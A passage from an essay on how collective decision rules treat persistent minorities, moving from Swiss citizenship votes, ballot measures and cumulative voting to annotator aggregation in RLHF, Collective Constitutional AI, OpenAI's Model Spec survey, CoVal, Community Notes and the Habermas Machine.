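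The experiment gives good evidence that people respond to the stakes, since each participant chose rules for 21 different sets of stakes. It gives no evidence about lasting blocs, because participants drew new stakes each time. It also suggests caution about asking the public to set a threshold for an AI system, because these participants made costly errors even though they knew the exact odds and had no side to favour.

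### Swiss votes on citizenship

In Switzerland, immigrants apply to their municipality for citizenship. In the 1990s about 79% of municipalities let residents vote on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at an assembly, while most of the others left the decision to an elected council. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) studied municipalities that held referendums on applicants and found that country of origin affected the results more than any other characteristic.

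Simply comparing the two kinds of municipality would prove little, because those that leave the decision to councils may also have more tolerant residents. But in 2003 the Federal Court ruled out secret ballots on applicants because voters could not give rejected applicants the reasons they were entitled to. A 2004 ruling put the same pressure on assemblies, and over the next few years about 600 municipalities had to hand the decision to their councils.

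In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner used this forced change as a natural experiment. They followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared each one with itself before and after the switch, adjusting for changes that affected all municipalities in the same year. Under popular voting, about 2% of eligible immigrants became citizens each year. Switching to a council added 1.2 percentage points, an increase of about 60% (95% confidence interval: 44% to 79%). In the three years after the switch, the estimated increase grew to well over 100%.

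Several checks support the conclusion that the switch caused the rise in naturalisation rates. In the five years before the switch, rates in the municipalities that later changed followed the same trend as elsewhere. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so a sudden improvement in the applicants can't explain the initial jump. Immigrants married to Swiss citizens could apply through a separate federal process, and their naturalisation rate didn't change when municipalities switched.

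Applicants did better under the councils even though the councils also decided by majority vote and applicants had no vote under either system. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute the improvement mainly to the councillors' duty to give reasons that a court could review. The gains were largest for applicants from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey, who faced the most hostility, and in places with strong support for the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party. Switching to councils had almost no effect where that party was weak. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils also approved more people in the year after successful appeals, but popular assemblies didn't.

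The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the switch mattered. The switch changed both who decided and what they had to justify, and nobody measured the councillors' private opinions. But if councillors were simply more tolerant than voters, the gains would probably have been similar in friendly and hostile places.

### Ballot measures and local elections in the United States

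Studies of American ballot measures reach opposite conclusions partly because they measure different things. Barbara Gamble found in 1997 that measures on civil rights often restricted the rights of minorities. In 2002, Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch found that minority voters were usually on the winning side of California's propositions.

A minority can win most votes and still lose the ones about its own rights. Suppose a group votes with the majority on ninety measures about roads, taxes and schools, and loses on ten measures about its rights. Its members win 90% of the time, yet they lose one right after another. An average success rate is a poor measure of harm unless researchers also record what each vote was about.

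Neither count shows that direct voting caused the result because, as Hainmueller and Hangartner point out, counting a minority's defeats doesn't show what a legislature would have decided. Legislatures passed almost all of the laws that segregated the American South. Comparing states with and without ballot initiatives doesn't isolate the effect of direct voting either, since initiatives are much rarer in the South, which has a different history of race relations.

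A ballot measure can also make later victories harder for a minority. *Fiduciary Voters?* (Rave, 2016) describes how Michigan voters amended the state constitution to ban racial preferences in public education. When the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2014, Justice Sotomayor objected that the majority, after losing in the ordinary political process, had moved the question to a level where minorities find it harder to win. Justice Kennedy answered that the voters had only withdrawn a favoured status that the state had never been obliged to grant. On either view, a majority used a constitutional rule, which is hard to change and is supposed to restrain majorities.

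Cumulative voting applies to elections for several seats at once. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give several to one candidate. American courts have recommended it where local elections left minorities without fair representation. If 100 people elect a ten-member council, a minority of ten voters can give one candidate all 100 of their votes. The other ninety voters have 900 votes, too few to give ten candidates more than 100 each, so the minority is sure of a seat. With nine seats the majority could force a tie, and with fewer it could take every seat.

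Casella, Palfrey and Riezman cite studies of real elections as evidence that cumulative voting helps minorities. But Casella, Guo and Jiang, in *Minority turnout and representation under cumulative voting* (2023), point out that cumulative voting's promising record also reflects minority activism, which could have raised turnout under any system. To isolate the effect of the rule, they ran a laboratory experiment in which voting had a cost. The theory predicts that cumulative voting raises the minority's share of seats and its turnout relative to the majority's. An earlier version of the paper, *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (2021), reports strong support for the theory.

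A seat gives the ten a voice in the council's debates, but their member would still lose nine to one on each of the ten questions.

### When the voters are annotators

In RLHF, as in the storable-votes experiment, one system settles many questions, and the same people, here the ten, may be on the losing side of most of them. A developer could therefore give each annotator a limited number of extra votes to add to the judgements she cares about most. The developer would need to record who made each judgement and how many extra votes she had left.

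It would also require annotators to plan. The students knew how many proposals were coming and the range of possible values, and they earned money when their side won. An annotator sees one pair of answers at a time, usually doesn't know what will come later, and is paid whether or not the finished model follows her judgement, so she has little reason to save a vote for a later question. Software could plan for her, much as learned models voted for whole countries in the Moral Machine test, but it would first have to estimate how much she cares about each question.

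Annotators seldom meet, so they can't bargain or coordinate as voters do. This hurts a minority in one way, since minority groups used their votes much more consistently when Casella, Palfrey and Riezman let group members exchange messages. It helps in another, because a majority that can't coordinate is less able to block a minority that saves its votes.

People in ordinary institutions can sometimes refuse to take part, which gives them leverage. Rave notes that investors will commit money to a company run by majority vote only if they have some assurance that the majority won't exploit them. Courts provide that assurance by requiring majority shareholders not to oppress the minority. The ten have no such leverage if everyone must live with the same AI system. An annotator can quit, but the data then lacks her judgements and she still has to live with the result.

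The Swiss protection depends less on strategy. A developer could require written reasons whenever the system overrides a group's repeated objection, and let an outside body review those reasons. This would also help people who never worked as annotators. But Swiss courts could enforce an existing legal rule against rejecting applicants because of their origin. For most of the ten questions, the two groups would first have to agree on which reasons are unacceptable.

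## AI systems shaped by public input and what people say they want

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned the votes into a constitution, a list of written principles, and trained a language model on it.

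### Agreement across opinion groups

The software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The team then gave each statement a score, called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

A statement that everyone accepts scores 1, and a statement that one group unanimously rejects scores 0. The team selected statements from the highest score down until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off score was therefore 0.723.

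Suppose Polis had put the ninety in one group and the ten in the other. With simple shares, the scores would be as follows.

| Statement | Support among the 90 | Support among the 10 | Overall support | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer to one of the ten questions | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 | Excluded |
| The minority's answer to the same question | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0 | Excluded |
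| A statement that only three of the ten oppose | 100% | 70% | 97% | 0.70 | Excluded |
| A statement that only 24 of the ninety oppose | 73% | 100% | 76% | 0.73 | Included |

If three of the ten object to a statement, it fails even though the other 97 people support it. But the ten can pass a statement of their own only if at least 66 of the ninety agree. The rule therefore works like a minority veto. When neither answer to the disputed question becomes a principle, the model must still respond when the question comes up. Its behaviour then depends on its other principles and the rest of its training, over which the ten have no veto.

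Something like this happened in the real vote, where two statements failed because the groups didn't agree on them. One would have put the common good above individual rights, and the other would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. A statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed because too few people supported it overall. The team published the anonymised votes, so anyone can check what happened to an unpopular statement.

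A minority has this veto only if Polis puts it in a group of its own. The smaller of the two groups in the real vote contained more than a third of the participants, so a minority of 10% could easily have been inside a larger group. If Polis had put the ten with thirty people who shared most of their other opinions, a statement that all ten opposed and everybody else supported would have scored 30/40 × 60/60 = 0.75 and become a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of rule by the majority. That criticism is correct only for a minority that doesn't get its own group.

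The moderators also removed some of the hardest questions before the vote. For example, they excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. This issue is similar to whether a system should warn a third party of a danger, and it becomes a practical concern once a system can send messages. The remaining questions were mostly uncontroversial, and Huang and colleagues found that participants tended to agree.

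To test the result, the team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and language. On a test of political opinions, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, so even if a minority got a principle into the constitution, the model could still override it whenever it conflicted with another.

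### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of contested requests. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and researchers looked for where the two rankings differed.

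OpenAI decided what to change through two proposal procedures and an internal review, not a single voting rule. In one procedure, a language model proposed amendments and kept those that improved agreement with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed amendments after reading the responses, and a language model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted, deferred or rejected each proposal, also weighing safety policy and practical constraints. OpenAI warned that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely.

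Selecting amendments for agreement works like a majority vote, so it favours a group of ninety over the other ten on every question that divides them. OpenAI acknowledged this limit, focusing on preferences shared across the crowd and leaving disagreement among participants to future research. Its headline result was that people agreed with the Model Spec's ranking about 80% of the time, but we can't tell from this result whether anyone was consistently left out. The figure would be about the same if everyone agreed on four questions in five, or if ninety people agreed 89% of the time and ten people never did.

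*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up dataset, preserves more of the disagreement. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and wrote criteria of their own. The full version of the dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, including some that contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. For example, on a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core version omits a participant's criterion that the answer include relevant Islamic context.

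The scoring formula for the full version treats small groups in an unexpected way. When an answer meets a criterion, it gains

average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4).

If all 100 people rate the same criterion, the ten can make its average negative only if the ninety care very little about it. Even if each of the ten gives it −10, the ninety can outweigh them with an average of just over 1.1. But when a participant writes a new criterion, she is the only one who rates it. If she gives it a 10, it counts for 10 × 1 = 10 points, as much as a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). One person can therefore have a lot of influence by writing a new criterion, whether or not anyone else agrees with it.

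In a later test, the two versions predicted people's preferences about equally well. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. This shows that the core version keeps most of what predicts the average participant's choices. But the ten have little reason to be reassured, because a scoring method can lose everything that distinguishes them and still predict the average well.

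The documents that govern current models treat disagreement mainly as a question of how a model should discuss contested topics. Under the Model Spec, a model should generally help with requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one of several ways for the public to influence the Spec, which keeps changing. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should take objectors seriously and, where it can, act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. This is close to the contractualist standard, but the constitution has no procedure for cases in which the ten reject one course of action and the ninety reject the other.

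### Community Notes

The largest working system that requires agreement across groups is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), the system used majority rule until March 2022, when it began to require agreement between people with different points of view. Meta has since adopted a similar system.

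Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain the method. The software places every rater and every note on a single line, using nothing but past ratings, so that people who rate alike end up close together. Leaving aside adjustments for the overall average and for how generous each rater is, it then fits

predicted rating = note's general helpfulness + rater's position × note's position.

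X publishes a note only if its general helpfulness is high enough and it passes some further checks. Suppose the ninety are at +1 on the line and the ten at −1, and a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful. If the ninety all like a note and the ten all dislike it, the note's helpfulness plus its position must equal 1, and its helpfulness minus its position must equal 0, so both are 0.5. The average rating is 0.9, but the software attributes half of the majority's approval to the majority's point of view. A note that only the ten like also gets a helpfulness of 0.5, so neither group can get a note published without some support from the other.

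This protection depends on where zero falls on the line. If the software put the ninety at 0.1 and the ten at −0.9, the majority's note would have a general helpfulness of 0.9, the same as under an ordinary average. The ratings alone can't determine which zero is right, because shifting every rater by the same amount and adjusting the notes' helpfulness gives exactly the same predictions. The zero is instead set by a penalty on large values, which is there to prevent overfitting, so whether a small group has a veto could depend on a setting that nobody chose for that purpose.

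A single line also represents only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people differ along at least two lines. They interpret the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided people little over trust, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second line to the model would show that people at one end of it support the notes that divide people over trust, which the present system cannot record. It would not by itself get these notes published, because their general helpfulness is low with or without the second line.

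A small minority on the second line has a different problem. Suppose the ten object to a note for reasons unrelated to left and right, and are split evenly between the two political camps. Each camp then gives the note an average of 0.9, so its general helpfulness is 0.9, and X would probably publish it despite their objections.

Requiring agreement also means that most notes never appear. X publishes about 11% of those with enough ratings to analyse. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, cites a report that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to get enough agreement. Raters can block a note because they honestly disagree with it or because they want to suppress a correction, and the ratings look alike. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters. The algorithm made few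 mistakes when every rater rated every note. In a larger and more realistic simulation, where each rater rated only some notes, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished under every condition.

The most active raters on Community Notes have much more influence than others. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are more polarised than the rest. When they reran the published algorithm without a few of these most active raters, the set of visible notes changed substantially. These raters are few in number, but they do not necessarily share a minority opinion.

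People with minority views seem to have adapted to the system in a way that weakens it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) studied the platform after it began judging contributors by how well their ratings matched the eventual consensus. Over time, contributors in the minority increasingly rated as the majority did, apparently because they anticipated the outcome, and controversial topics received fewer notes than others. If the ten vote with the ninety to protect their standing, the software will record agreement between groups that still disagree.

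### Statements written for a whole group

In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to write consensus statements that a divided group could accept. People in small groups gave their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model drafted several statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would like each draft. The system then ranked the drafts by a welfare function, which could be a plain sum of these predictions or a rule that favours the least satisfied people. Participants preferred the system's statements to the best opinions written by people in the group more than 65% of the time.

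Bakker and colleagues also secretly left out some members' opinions when generating a statement, and those members were more likely to reject it. This is good evidence that the statements depended on what each person had written and were not just bland enough to please anyone.

Michael Henry Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed the method into the Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024. The system drafts statements from people's opinions, predicts how each person would rank them, and simulates an election. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Across studies with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. An analysis of the texts found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

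The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which always picks a Condorcet winner (a statement that beats every other one head-to-head) if there is one. If the ninety all preferred a statement that left the ten out, it would win. The ten therefore depend on the majority being willing to accept a more generous statement, as participants in these experiments often were. A statement can also give both sides, which a system can't do when it must act one way or the other. Average agreement can rise because the majority has learned something or because the minority has given up, so greater agreement doesn't necessarily benefit the minority.

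Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues tried a proportional alternative in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). They used language models to produce five statements that together represented 100 people's opinions about personalised chatbots, and 93 of the 100 felt mostly or perfectly represented. As with condensed rankings, five statements are too few to guarantee one to a group of ten people. Even with ten statements, a developer would still have to decide which of them the system should follow.

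### Which rule people choose

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues published five studies testing Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own position. The 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. In one version, they played a game in which some players could collect resources much more easily than others. The assistant could either raise the group's total as much as possible or give priority to the worst-off. People who didn't know their position chose priority for the worst-off more often than people who did, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, which is some evidence against Harsanyi's view that people who don't know their position would simply maximise their expected gain.

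But everyone in the game wanted more resources, so the disadvantaged players were not dissenters, and the assistant could help them without doing anything the others thought was wrong. The results support sharing an AI system's benefits with the worst-off much more strongly than letting them decide how it behaves.

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine asked participants to choose the best compromise between groups with conflicting preferences. They compared the choices with two rules, one that adds up an option's value to each group and one that multiplies those values (the Nash product). If one option is worth 100 to one group and 10 to another, and a second is worth 60 and 40, the first has the higher sum and the second the higher product. When the two rules gave different answers, participants strongly preferred the option with the higher product.

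This is evidence that adding up utilities is not the neutral default many researchers take it to be. However, Moore and colleagues supplied the numbers, so participants never had to decide whether a group was exaggerating or whether its wishes deserved to count. Participants also judged a compromise from outside. People might choose differently if they belonged to the ninety and had to accept something they thought was wrong as part of the compromise.

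### Lasting disagreement and noise in the data

Surveys show that people's preferences about AI vary widely, but they seldom show that the same people are repeatedly outvoted. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of conversations with 21 language models. This lets researchers compare groups, and Kirk and colleagues found that the models' ranking depended on whose ratings they counted. In 2025 Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for a dataset called Community Alignment, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. This creates a problem before aggregation, because annotators can't choose an answer that no model offers. If every candidate answer reflects the majority's outlook, the minority can only indicate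 which one they dislike least.

PRISM also contains evidence that ratings are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person rated two very similar conversations, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, 36% of pairs differed by that much. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical exchanges differently. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine view that had not yet settled.

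PluriHarms is also the dataset in which removing the least consistent annotators flipped 18.6% of the majority's verdicts on harm. Those flips come mostly from close votes. Suppose 54 people call a request harmless and 46 call it harmful, and a filter removes 15 from the first group and 5 from the second. The vote is then 39 to 41, and the verdict flips. On a question that splits people 90 to 10, the filter would have to remove more than 80 of the 90 to flip the verdict, but it could remove all 10 people in the minority without changing it. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of changed verdicts whether a filter has erased a lasting minority.

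Filtering out inconsistent annotators might well erase a minority. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter need not remove more people from any particular social group. But inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. If people in the minority sincerely think a system should refuse less often, the filter may remove more people on their side than on the other.

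Following the same people from question to question separates a lasting minority from noise better, but it takes many questions if people often make mistakes. Suppose people answer against their own views a quarter of the time, roughly the rate of inconsistency that Xu and Jurgens cite. Over 100 questions that divide the two groups, a member of the minority would oppose the majority's answer about 75 times, someone clicking at random about 50 times, and a member of the majority about 25 times. Chance would usually shift these totals by only four or five, so the three kinds of people are easy to tell apart. With only ten questions, the totals overlap too much. A filter that kept only people who never contradicted themselves would remove nearly everybody, including the minority.

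*Auditing the Auditors* proposes a related remedy for Community Notes. The platform would judge contributors by how stable their ratings are, after allowing for their usual outlook, instead of by how often they agree with the consensus. Someone who always disagrees could then keep her influence as long as she disagreed predictably. But an annotator who misread the scale and thought 100 meant harmless would also disagree predictably. A few questions with obvious answers would expose her mistake, since the ten dissenters would presumably answer those the same way as the ninety.
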